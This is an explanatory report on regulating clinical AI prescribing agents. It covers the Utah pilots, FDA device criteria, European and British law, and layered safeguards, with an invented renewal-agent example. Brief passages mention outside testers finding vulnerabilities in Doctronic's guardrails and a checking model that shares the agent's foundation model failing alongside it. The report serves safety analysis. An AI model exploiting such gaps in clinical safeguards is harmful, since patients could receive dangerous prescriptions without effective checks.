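# Regulating clinical AI agents: device law, layered safeguards and acceptable failure

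## Clinical AI agents, medical devices and layered safeguards

A clinical AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and carry out several steps of a clinical task, often with outside tools such as a patient record or a prescribing system. An agent might question a patient about symptoms, look up recent blood tests and then renew a prescription, with little or no human review of each step. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces federal law on the sale of medical devices, including software, while state law governs who may practise medicine. Both are largely based on the assumption that a licensed person decides how to use a device. That assumption is harder to maintain when software sends prescriptions to pharmacies. Companies that build agents try to contain errors by layering safeguards, so that one catches what another misses. Much of the regulatory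 debate is about how much to rely on these layered safeguards.

### From predictive model to agent

Most medical AI to date has been predictive. A predictive model takes a fixed kind of input, such as a scan or a row of vital signs, and returns an outline, a label or a risk score. Its results are generally reproducible even when nobody can fully explain them, as FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) points out. Generative models learn from far broader data and produce new text or images, so the same question can get different answers. They also "hallucinate", producing false content that can look authentic. Product companies seldom train these models themselves. They adapt a foundation model, a large general-purpose model whose developer usually has no medical device in mind.

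A chatbot uses a generative model to answer questions, and the person reading the answer decides what to do. An agent takes a goal, works out a series of steps, calls outside tools, and uses each result to choose the next step. It finishes with an action that changes something beyond the conversation, such as placing an order in a hospital record or sending a message to a pharmacy. If the agent misreads a dose early on, the error carries into every later step, and the patient may never see the intermediate result that would have revealed it.

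Definitions of agentic AI differ on borderline cases. In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that seeks comment and sets no policy. According to a summary by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the paper describes agentic systems as ones that can autonomously plan and execute multi-step tasks or use external tools. Because of the "or", a literal reading includes a chatbot that only looks up a drug in a database. Agents are hard to regulate because they combine several unsupervised steps with a real effect at the end.

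### Agents in use in 2026

The best-documented clinical agent in the United States belongs to Doctronic, a company that renews prescriptions in Utah under a special agreement with the state. *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), an article in the journal JAMA Health Forum, describes it as an autonomous AI agent covering 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out the workflow:

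1. The patient opens an account, proves their identity through an outside verification service, and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software reads the label and matches the name on it to the patient.
3. It queries Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions, for anything more recent. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a physician.
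4. It takes a history centred on the drug: what the patient takes it for, whether it works, side effects, other medicines, allergies, new illnesses, overdue laboratory tests.
5. It applies clinical guidelines and either sends a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days to the pharmacy or passes the case to a physician.

The agent may not start a new drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled substance. For the first 250 patients, physicians check every renewal before it goes out, and for the next 1,000 they review every decision afterwards. After that, they review 5–10% of renewals each month.

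So far the agent has been supervised more closely than the word "autonomous" suggests. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reported that after seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, with a doctor approving each renewal. Over the first five months, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. These figures are weak evidence of how the agent would perform unsupervised, because the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Utah has since begun an independent evaluation.

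In October 2026 Utah let an agent from Nolla Health write initial prescriptions for acne, a larger step than renewals because no earlier clinician has chosen the drug. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports that the agent works under physician oversight, with three stages of review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) lists two companion pilots, one for prescription refills and one for care plans in pelvic floor therapy. Vaidya (2026), in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*, reports that all three pilots could eventually provide care without human review.

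### What device regulation does

A product, including software, is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to diagnose, treat, prevent or monitor disease. The product's claims, labelling and design show this intended use. A foundation model sold as a general writing assistant is not a device, but an app that uses the same model and is marketed for deciding whether a heart patient should stay on a blood thinner probably is. Intended use is harder to determine for generative models, since a system that can answer almost any medical question has no obvious boundary on its use. The FDA acknowledged in 2024 that it may struggle to classify a device whose intended use is poorly defined. Congress has also excluded some software from the definition, including administrative tools, electronic patient records and certain clinical decision support software, which informs a clinician's decision.

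For products inside the definition, the level of regulation follows risk. Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) outlines the American scheme, in which Class I covers low-risk devices, Class II moderate risk and Class III high risk. Every manufacturer, whatever the class, must register with the FDA, list its devices, run a quality management system and report adverse events. Many devices also need premarket review, an assessment before they may go on sale. There are three main routes:

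- **510(k):** the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market.
- **De Novo:** the FDA classifies a new type of device that poses low or moderate risk and has no such predecessor.
- **Premarket approval:** the manufacturer of a Class III device submits clinical evidence that it is safe and effective.

In the European Union, by contrast, member states designate independent organisations, called notified bodies, to assess all but the lowest-risk devices before sale. Britain calls its equivalents approved bodies.

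After selling a device, an American manufacturer must report harms and generally has to go back to the FDA before making a significant change to it. The exception is a change covered by a predetermined change control plan, a list of future modifications that the agency authorised along with the device. This scheme is built around reviewing a device at one point in time, on the assumption that it will stay much the same. That assumption suited scanners and pacemakers better than it suits software built on another company's foundation model, which may change every few months.

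In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted about 1,450 AI-enabled devices that the FDA had authorised, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology and mostly through the 510(k) pathway. None appeared to use generative AI. The closest to an authorised generative AI device was a patient-facing application from RecovryAI, to which the FDA had granted breakthrough designation. This status brings closer contact with reviewers during development and faster review, but does not permit sale. Doctronic's agent was already live by June 2026, so it seems to have reached patients without a federal device authorisation.

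It could do so partly because American law leaves the practice of medicine to the states. The FDA decides which products companies may sell, while state licensing boards decide who may diagnose and prescribe. Federal law also bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's choice to use a legally marketed device on a patient. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not enforce the rules against unlicensed practice when Doctronic's software authorises a renewal, and it relaxes some telehealth requirements. A state cannot waive federal law, so the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to all of it, including the duty to obtain any federal permits. However, Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene.

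In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension and complaining that they had learned of it only once it was running. The state declined the next day in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). According to Fierce Healthcare, officials said in the reply that companies in the programme must submit a detailed deployment and safety plan, which the state vets thoroughly. Under Doctronic's plan, a physician approves every renewal at first, but later phases replace that approval with checks after the fact.

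### Layered safeguards

A safeguard layer is one of several measures, technical or human, each meant to stop errors that the others miss, so that no single measure has to be perfect. Nuclear engineers developed the idea most fully, under the military name "defence in depth". A reactor has nested physical barriers: the fuel pellet, its metal cladding, the sealed cooling circuit and the containment building. Designers add successive lines of action to prevent faults, detect and control those that occur anyway, keep an accident from growing, and protect people nearby if radioactive material escapes.

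Medicine took up the idea mainly through the British psychologist James Reason, who set out his "Swiss cheese model" for doctors in the British Medical Journal in 2000. Each defence is a slice of cheese with holes in it, and a patient comes to harm when the holes in all the slices line up. Some holes come from slips by the people treating the patient. Others, which Reason called latent conditions, go unnoticed for years in the design of a ward, a form or a computer system. An out-of-date guideline in an agent's instructions would be a latent condition affecting every patient the agent handled.

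Both pictures depend on the layers failing separately. A common-cause failure occurs when one cause defeats several layers at once. At the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the outside power supply and the tsunami that followed flooded most of the emergency generators, so backups that had seemed separate failed together.

Clinical agents usually have some version of six layers. The table sets each beside its nearest counterpart in Utah's agreement with Doctronic.

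| Layer | How it works | In the Doctronic agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on action | The agent has no means or permission to act outside a narrow task | Renewals only, from a fixed drug list, with no controlled substances |
| Fixed rules | Ordinary code blocks or diverts any case that meets a set condition | A newer prescription with a different dose sends the case to a physician |
| Checking model | A second AI model reads the agent's work and flags errors | A language model acting "as a judge" reviews all patient interactions |
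| Human review | A clinician approves, rejects or samples decisions | Physician review in three phases; pharmacists can refer any renewal to a doctor |
| Monitoring | Staff track errors, complaints and harms over time | Logs of every decision point and monthly reports to the state |
| Means of stopping | Someone can halt the agent | The state may end the agreement at any time, for any reason |

These layers have different weaknesses. Fixed rules are consistent and easy to test, but they cover only the situations foreseen by the people who wrote them. A checking model can catch a worrying remark in free text that no rule anticipated, though it can also misread the remark. Human reviewers are licensed and bring outside knowledge, but they get tired. Monitoring cannot protect the first patient affected by an error, and it can limit the number affected later only if someone has the authority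 to stop the agent when monitoring shows a problem.

Safeguards that work for ordinary patients may still fail against someone trying to get round them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy disclosed in *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, its status page on the pilot, that outside testers who attacked Doctronic's system had found potential vulnerabilities. The office judged that the guardrails substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, and about three months into the pilot it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. But a physician authorised every request during those months, so that record cannot show what the automated safeguards would have caught by themselves.

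In device standards, a risk control is a measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm, and residual risk is the risk that remains after all the controls are in place.

### An invented example: the renewal agent

A hypothetical company sells primary care clinics an agent simpler than Doctronic's. The agent renews prescriptions for two blood pressure drugs, amlodipine and lisinopril, and for apixaban, a blood thinner that protects people with an irregular heartbeat against stroke. It can only renew the same drug at the same dose for up to 90 days, or decline and pass the request to the clinic.

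When a patient asks for a renewal, the agent opens the clinic's record and retrieves the last prescription, recent blood pressure readings and kidney tests. It asks the patient about symptoms, bleeding, falls and new medicines, then drafts a decision with a short summary of its reasons. A proposed renewal has to pass three safeguards before it reaches the pharmacy:

- **The rule check** is ordinary code. It confirms that the drug and dose match the last prescription a clinician wrote, that the kidney test is recent enough, and that no other drug in the record appears on a list of dangerous combinations.
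- **The checking model** is a second AI model. It reads the whole conversation along with the proposed renewal and looks for reasons to refuse.
- **The clinician's review** comes last. A doctor or nurse practitioner at the clinic sees the agent's summary and approves or rejects the renewal.

The company also monitors outcomes across all the clinics, and either the company or a clinic can switch the agent off.

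Whether an agent has access to the patient's health record is a deliberate choice. Doctronic's agent works largely from the photograph, the prescription network and the patient's own answers. Whether it should also have to consult the record held by the patient's usual doctor was contentious enough that the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy devoted a separate paper to it, *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

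The harm from a wrongly approved renewal depends on the drug. Another 90 days of amlodipine may cause swollen ankles or dizziness, while staying on apixaban may cause bleeding in the stomach or brain. Refusing a renewal can also cause harm, since a patient who runs out of apixaban loses its protection against stroke.

Suppose a woman taking the anticoagulant apixaban mentions, halfway through a long answer about her knee, that she has been buying ibuprofen and that her stools have turned black. Ibuprofen adds to the risk of bleeding, and black stools can be a sign of it. She bought the ibuprofen without a prescription, so it is not in her record and the rule check does not flag it. If the agent overlooks the remark, the checking model may still catch it, though the chance is smaller if both use the same foundation model and tend to misread the same kinds of sentence. The clinician would recognise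 the danger at once, but sees only a summary written by the agent that missed the remark.

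## When a clinical agent is a medical device

An agent that decides whether a patient should stay on a blood thinner plainly fits the American definition of a medical device, so its status depends on whether one of Congress's exclusions for software applies. The most relevant exclusion covers software that advises a clinician.

### The definition and the four criteria

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a medical device. The definition, as quoted in FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), covers articles intended to affect the structure or function of the body as well as those related to disease.

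In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act added section 520(o), which takes five kinds of software function out of that definition. Besides administrative tools, electronic patient records and some clinical decision support, the text on govinfo, the US government's publishing site, lists software for a healthy lifestyle that has nothing to do with disease and tools that store or display laboratory results. Record and laboratory tools lose their exclusion if the maker intends them to interpret the data. Decision support has to meet all four of these criteria:

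1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, either about a patient or of a general kind, such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
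4. It enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that the maker does not intend the professional to rely primarily on them.

Congress allowed the FDA to regulate otherwise excluded software in two cases. The agency can regulate a record, laboratory or decision support function if it finds that using the function would probably have serious adverse health consequences. It must first publish a proposed order and take comments for at least 30 days. It can also regulate any software that meets the statutory test for Class III, the highest risk class.

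### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA issued its first final guidance on the four criteria in 2022 and interpreted them strictly. Akin Gump's *FDA Changes Direction in Final CDS Guidance* (2022) noted that several types of software that would have qualified under a 2019 draft no longer did. Critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, argued that the agency had imposed conditions with little basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

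On 6 January 2026, FDA replaced its 2022 guidance without asking for public comment. In *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) called that unusual for changes of this size. The current text, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and differs from the 6 January version only by a minor correction. The guidance is not binding, so a court would start from the statute.

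| Criterion | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No images or signals | One measurement is information, while continuous sampling is a signal, with a continuum between | Much the same; routine vital signs from separate visits generally do not form a pattern |
| 2. Medical information | The kind of information that clinicians normally discuss with each other or with patients | Wider: information can qualify if accepted sources support its relevance to care |
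| 3. Recommendations to a professional | Software that gives a single specific output, or a risk score for a disease, is a device | A single output still fails, but the FDA will not enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate |
| 4. Independent review | Extensive disclosure of how the software works | A summary of the method may do, with the most useful information first |

The change to criterion 3 matters most. A tool that gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments meets the criterion, but one that names a single antibiotic does not and is still legally a device. But when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria, the FDA now intends to exercise "enforcement discretion", meaning it would not enforce the device requirements. Gonzalez and Newberger did not see why the agency had not simply interpreted the criterion more broadly.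 They pointed out that it can later withdraw its enforcement discretion.

This leniency does not extend to software for urgent decisions. It can cover software that predicts a patient's future risk of cardiovascular events from blood pressure, smoking and a blood test, but not if the software predicts an event within the next 24 hours. The FDA did not say where between those two the cutoff falls. Software that detects sepsis or stroke and raises an alarm fails criteria 3 and 4, because a clinician in a hurry has no time to check the reasoning. The FDA links this to automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow bad advice or fail to act because no prompt appeared.

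To help clinicians independently review the software's output, the FDA recommends telling them what the software is for, which inputs it uses, how its developers built and validated it, and what is missing or unusual in the patient's data. In one FDA example, developers trained a tool on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites to list follow-up options after a mammogram. The tool is a device because it does not show the clinician which variables drove its recommendation. Products built on language models may have trouble supporting independent review, because a model can write a fluent explanation that does not reflect how it reached its answer.

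### Agents that act, and agents that speak to patients

An agent that sends a prescription renewal to a pharmacy without a clinician's involvement fails criteria 3 and 4, because it makes no recommendation to a professional and no professional reviews the basis for its decision. The FDA's enforcement discretion for software that gives a single recommendation does not cover this agent, since such software must still meet the other criteria.

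The FDA says software also meets the definition of a device if it supports or gives recommendations to patients or caregivers instead of professionals. Its example is an app that calculates a diabetic patient's insulin dose before a meal. Under other policies, the FDA does not enforce device requirements for some low-risk patient software, but it did not write those policies for software that prescribes.

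The hypothetical agent that renews amlodipine, lisinopril and apixaban is a closer case, because a clinician approves every renewal. It reads individual kidney results and blood pressure readings, which count as medical information. (A continuous feed from a wearable monitor would be a signal and fail criterion 1.) It proposes only one action, so it would need the FDA's leniency on single recommendations. It probably fails criterion 4 as designed, since the clinician sees only the agent's summary. To disagree with the agent, a clinician would need information such as the patient's remark about ibuprofen and black stools. Showing the clinician the conversation and the relevant records would strengthen the company's claim to the exclusion. Dropping the approval step would end that claim, even if the software were otherwise unchanged. Review after the fact, as planned for later stages in Utah,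 does not restore it, because the agent has already acted.

The FDA has already treated one patient-facing agent as a device. UpDoc, an app for adults with type 2 diabetes, talks to patients by voice or text and gives them insulin instructions under a plan that their clinician sets. The agency cleared it in December 2025, and the company announced the clearance in June 2026. McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* reports that the company calls the app the first cleared medical software to use patient-facing large language models. According to Steptoe's *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*, a fixed algorithm chooses the dose and the model handles only the conversation.

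FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc refers to a "Conversation Service" and never mentions a language model. That may explain why the Congressional Research Service found no authorised device that appeared to use generative AI. UpDoc's maker asked for clearance, so nobody contested FDA's jurisdiction, but the case still shows that a patient-facing treatment agent is not exempt from device law just because it works from a clinician's plan.

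Makers of consumer products may hope to qualify as "general wellness" instead. The FDA loosened that policy on the same day in January. A wristband may now estimate blood pressure without device review if the maker intends the figure only for wellness, validates it and makes no medical claims. Months earlier, the agency had told WHOOP, a maker of fitness wearables, that measuring blood pressure was inherently diagnostic. The looser policy still excludes any product whose advertising, interface or functionality includes treatment guidance or prompts for specific clinical action, so an agent that advises on a patient's medicines does not qualify. A wellness product may suggest that the user see a professional, but without naming a disease or calling a reading abnormal. Gonzalez and Newberger expect that to confuse people.

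### Europe and Britain

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) includes software in its definition of a medical device and lists prediction and prognosis among the medical purposes, alongside diagnosis, prevention, monitoring and treatment. It does not cover lifestyle software, or general-purpose software even when a hospital uses it. It has no equivalent to the US exclusion for software whose advice a clinician can review.

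National regulators and the European Commission explain how this applies to software in their guidance document MDCG 2019-11, revised in June 2025. The main conditions are that the software does more with data than store, transmit or simply search it, that it does so for the benefit of individual patients, and that its purpose falls within the definition. A renewal agent meets all three. The regulation does not override national law on the delivery of medical care, so an agent could need both a device certificate and permission under a country's prescribing rules.

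European device law can also cover software that American device law does not. In *Snitem and Philips France* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice held that a software function that helps doctors prescribe by checking patient data for contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a medical device, even though the software never touches the body. The FDA lists alerts to clinicians about drug interactions and allergies as examples of functions that can fall outside device law. The rule check in the hypothetical renewal agent could therefore be a device function in the EU and, if sold separately to clinicians, not be regulated as one in the United States.

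Great Britain's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are based on the older European directives, while Northern Ireland follows current EU law. The definition of a device in the British rules does not mention prediction or prognosis, so it is less clear whether software that only forecasts risk is covered. This omission makes little difference to an agent that treats people. The British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, usually regards decision support software as a device if it applies automated reasoning, even a simple dose calculation.

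### Four hard cases

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. This is lightly regulated in the United States, where the FDA counts patient summaries among the functions that can satisfy criterion 3. The scribe's status is less clear if it also queues orders. If the doctor says "let's go up to 20 milligrams" and the scribe prepares that prescription, it has recorded the doctor's decision. If nobody mentioned the dose and the scribe prepares a higher one because the blood pressure was high, it has made a treatment recommendation and must meet all four criteria to be excluded from device regulation. If the order goes out unless the doctor cancels it, the scribe is acting, and the exclusion no longer applies. A scribe could also lose the exclusion by analysing sounds. The FDA treats software that analyses the sound of a cough to diagnose bronchitis as processing a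 signal, and the same would apply to a scribe that listened for breathlessness. The threshold is lower in Britain, where NHS England advised in 2025 that plain transcription is probably not a device but summarising with generative AI probably is.

A general chatbot raises a different problem because its maker disclaims medical use, but many people use it for medical purposes. The test in American regulations is the seller's objective intent, so a disclaimer is evidence but does not settle the matter. The disclaimer is fairly convincing for a general assistant with no medical features, but much less so if the company advertises help with managing prescriptions or builds a tool that imports patient records. Law360 reports that courts have not yet dealt much with whether chatbots are devices or wellness products.

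European law gives more weight to the manufacturer's stated purpose. In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice held that equipment for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its manufacturer did not intend it for a medical purpose. The British regulator does not accept a general disclaimer when the manufacturer makes or implies medical claims elsewhere.

A single conversation can also move from information that could come from a leaflet to instructing a patient on treatment. For example, someone might ask a chatbot what lisinopril does, then mention a blood pressure reading of 165 over 100, then ask whether to take a second tablet tonight. In its August 2026 discussion paper, the FDA acknowledges that "non-directive" and "action-directing" information may lie on a continuum, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative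 AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA uses this idea mainly to grade risk by how far software directs or takes action and how serious an error would be.

A continuum is awkward for deciding whether a product is a device, because that is a yes-or-no question. Legally, it depends on the product's intended use, so one stray answer does not turn a chatbot into a device. But if a maker sees in its logs that users regularly get dosing instructions and doesn't change the product, it will be harder for the maker to argue that it intends only to inform. Blocking such answers and testing that the block works is more defensible.

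US law has a rule for agents that do several jobs. Suppose one product books appointments, sends bills and renews prescriptions. The FDA cannot regulate the booking and billing functions as devices, but when it reviews the renewal function, it may assess how the other two affect it. For example, if the booking function attached a request to the wrong patient's record, the renewal function would use the wrong kidney test. European guidance similarly lets manufacturers separate medical from non-medical modules and makes them responsible for defining the boundary. Both approaches assume there is a boundary, but it may be hard to find in an agent where one foundation model handles every task from the same instructions and conversation history.

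### A prescription-renewal agent authorised by a state

Doctronic's agent speaks to patients and is meant to eventually renew most prescriptions without prior review. It appears to be a device under the FDA's reading of the statute. The company's executives consider it part of the practice of medicine and would not say whether they had sought the FDA's permission, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026).

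The FDA has said little in public about its own jurisdiction. In April 2026 the physician Leana Wen wrote in The Washington Post that the agency had indicated that autonomous prescribing systems fall outside its scope (reported in Deseret News, 2026). This account is second-hand, and such a position would fit poorly with guidance the FDA had issued three months earlier. Also in April, Bressman (2026) found in *AI Prescribing Medications In Utah* that the agency had made no public comment on the pilot. In July a spokesperson told reporters that the FDA had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. That answer left open whether Doctronic needs authorisation, and so does the discussion paper, in which the FDA expressly declined to address whether its existing legal authority covers the approaches discussed.

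The agent can be seen as practicing medicine because it takes a history, weighs the risks and decides whether a patient should continue a drug. States have always decided who may do that. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, told IT Brief UK that the system could fall within state jurisdiction because it functions as a practitioner, and that the FDA could hold off on intervening. He also acknowledged the FDA's view that it can treat AI as a device when it is used to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Supporters of state control can also argue that the FDA reviews products against a defined use and has little experience judging something that works more like a clinician.

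The argument that a clinical agent is a device starts with section 201(h) of the statute, which covers articles intended for treating disease and has no exception for articles that do a professional's job. Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, concluded that the renewal agent meets the definition under FDA guidance. Federal law protects a practitioner's choice only among legally marketed devices, and that protection gives the maker no right to sell an unreviewed product.

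The device argument is stronger, mainly because the two categories do not exclude each other. A state can decide whether software may perform an act reserved for doctors, while the FDA decides whether a company may sell software for that purpose. A human doctor needs only the state's permission because a doctor is not a product. If the FDA chooses not to enforce the law against Doctronic, the agent's legal status stays the same, and a later administration could decide otherwise.

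The argument that Nolla's acne agent falls outside device law is even weaker. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes a "five-angle face scan" as part of producing a treatment plan. The FDA counts dermatology images as medical images, so if the software analyses the scan, it fails criterion 1, even while physicians approve every prescription.

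Drug law poses a separate problem. A pharmacy that dispenses a prescription drug without a prescription from a licensed practitioner is selling a misbranded drug, which is a crime. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, notes that it is unclear whether a "practitioner" can be non-human. A bill before Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would allow AI to qualify if the state authorises it and the FDA has approved, cleared or authorised it. Bressman reported in April that the bill had not left committee.

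### How far device law should reach

People who want device law to cover less usually begin with access to care. Wen described patients who cannot reach the right person for a refill, or who put off a required visit and go without their medicine, which is dangerous in conditions such as hypertension and diabetes. *The FDA's Hands-Off Approach to Medical AI Is a Win* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, credits the FDA's restraint with benefits for cost, access and consumer autonomy. Another argument is that a doctor who consults software remains responsible for the decision, much as with a textbook, and that federal review of every such tool would delay useful ones. Gonzalez and Newberger, who advise device companies, agree that the FDA has at times been too conservative about low-risk software, but warn that risk scores and likely diagnoses can endanger patients if nobody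 has properly validated them.

The argument from professional judgment works for software that a clinician actually checks. It does not apply to an agent that replaces the clinician, and it weakens when automation bias leads clinicians to stop checking carefully. Patients are even less able to check an agent's output. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that their limited expertise can make errors harder to recognise. A patient on a blood thinner may not know that a new stomach ulcer makes the next renewal dangerous. Alan Smith, the family physician who chairs Utah's medical licensing board, said that he often finds a patient's history has changed after six months. Daniel Aaron, a physician and law professor at the University of Utah, fears that the FDA's silence over Doctronic will bring more untested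 products to market.

Defenders of a narrow definition can reply that leaving patients untreated also harms them, and that a state can supervise a pilot more closely than a federal agency would. Both points are fair, but they are better arguments for quick, proportionate review than for no review. Device status need not mean years of trials. UpDoc obtained clearance with software documentation and usability studies, and the FDA's summary marks clinical studies as "not applicable". This should reassure companies worried about delay, but it also means that an agent can be cleared without clinical studies showing that it improves patients' health.

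## How autonomy and severity of harm set the level of regulation

Once a clinical agent counts as a medical device, regulators have to decide how much evidence and oversight to require. The main schemes grade medical software by how much harm an error could do, but they differ in how far a clinician's check on the output lowers the grade.

### Origin and status of the FDA discussion paper

The FDA addresses this question most fully in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which poses 26 questions. The paper follows two meetings of the agency's digital health advisory committee, in November 2024 and November 2025, which Covington describes as focused on generative AI devices. Comments closed on 19 October, and *GenAI*, an article from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), reports that more than 500 were filed.

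The paper does not change the law. FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and says it proposes no policy and sets no expectations about the evidence in future applications. The agency also does not address whether its existing powers would cover these ideas. In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) thinks the suggestions on design and premarket review fit within existing processes, while those on monitoring after release may need new authority.

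Formal guidance on agents could be years away. For AI devices in general, the FDA published a discussion paper in 2019, an action plan in 2021 and the key guidance documents after that. Covington points out that policy emerged by precedent in the meantime. The first predetermined change control plans appeared in 2020, several years before Congress authorised them. If the FDA handles agents the same way, individual decisions such as the UpDoc clearance may be a better guide to its practice than the discussion paper.

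### The two axes

The paper sketches a chart for placing individual software functions, so a product that does several jobs can occupy several places on it. The horizontal axis shows how independently the function acts, in four steps:

- **Non-directive information**, such as a score for the risk of a future heart attack or stroke.
- **Action-directing information**, such as telling a patient to seek emergency care.
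- **Supervised action**, which the software takes under a clinician's oversight.
- **Fully autonomous action.**

The vertical axis measures the harm, from limited to severe, that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Risk rises towards the corner of full autonomy and severe harm.

*FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares device applications, describes where five of the FDA's examples fall on the chart.

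| Example | What the software does | Place on the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Advises | Low |
| Whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain | Advises | High |
| How to adjust a dose of long-acting insulin | Advises | High |
| Antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Prescribes autonomously | Below the stroke example |
| Clot-dissolving treatment (thrombolysis) for stroke | Starts the orders autonomously | Above the strep example |

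Severity of harm explains most of the difference in regulation between these examples. Bad advice about poison ivy may leave someone with an itchy rash, while bad advice about chest pain can leave a heart attack untreated. Of the two autonomous functions, prescribing unnecessary antibiotics can cause side effects or an allergic reaction, but giving a clot-dissolving drug to the wrong patient can cause a fatal bleed in the brain. The word "confirmed" also matters, because it means a test has settled the diagnosis before the software prescribes anything.

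The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that an agent that acts alone does not automatically pose the highest risk. Software that only talks can also be dangerous. A chatbot that tells a man having a heart attack to stay at home could do far more damage than an agent that wrongly prescribes penicillin.

Lenz compares the two axes, autonomy and severity, to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk. With less oversight, a wrong output is more likely to hurt someone. The comparison is useful, but autonomy is only a rough stand-in for probability, because it affects whether anyone will catch an error and not how often the software makes one. An autonomous agent that errs once in 100,000 cases could harm fewer people than an advisory tool that errs once in 100, if busy doctors usually follow its advice. A manufacturer would therefore still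 need to measure the error rate.

### What moves a function on the chart

The risk can depend on who receives the output. The FDA is considering whether functions intended for patients carry more risk, because patients are less able to check an answer. It raises a similar question about generalists and specialists. A cardiologist might spot a poor suggestion about a rare heart rhythm that a family doctor would accept.

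Software can present significant risk even when it only provides information and doesn't direct anyone to act. One reason, according to Wilson Sonsini, is that users may have no way to check a measurement the software reports from a signal or laboratory sample.

The boundary between informing and directing is gradual. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that an output can become more directive as it becomes more specific, personal or action-oriented, even if it avoids words such as "recommend" and "should". Adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. If a patient has just reported black stools, telling them that "people with black stools on a blood thinner often need urgent care" is therefore close to an instruction.

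According to Innolitics, the FDA would judge a conversational system on the realistic course of a conversation, because a chat can move from giving facts to giving instructions. A company could not rely on the first answer being harmless and would have to examine where patients tend to take the conversation by the tenth answer.

The FDA also counts both under-escalation and over-escalation as errors when software decides whether to send a patient for more care. Under-escalation delays needed treatment. Over-escalation leads to unnecessary care, strains resources, frightens patients and, over time, erodes their trust in the tool. For the hypothetical agent that renews amlodipine, lisinopril and apixaban, the obvious under-escalation would be missing the woman's black stools. But if the agent sent every apixaban patient with a small bruise to hospital, patients might stop reporting bruises,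 and the agent would lose information it needs.

The chart has no separate region for agents. Hall Render reports that some agentic work, including care coordination and patient outreach, may fall outside device law. For agents that control another device or take clinically significant action, the FDA asks for views on their tools, their human oversight and how their actions build on each other, but it doesn't propose a separate framework. This gap matters because a low-risk function can be part of a chain that carries more risk.

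### International categories

The FDA's chart resembles an older one from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that includes the FDA. In 2014 the forum published four categories, with IV the highest, for software that is a medical device in its own right. The category depends on the seriousness of the patient's situation and the significance of the software's output.

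| Patient's situation | Informs care | Drives care | Treats or diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

Software informs care if it offers background or options. It drives care if its output guides the next step, for example by helping a clinician use a medicine safely. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on the output immediately or soon. The categories are not legally binding, but regulators have borrowed from them.

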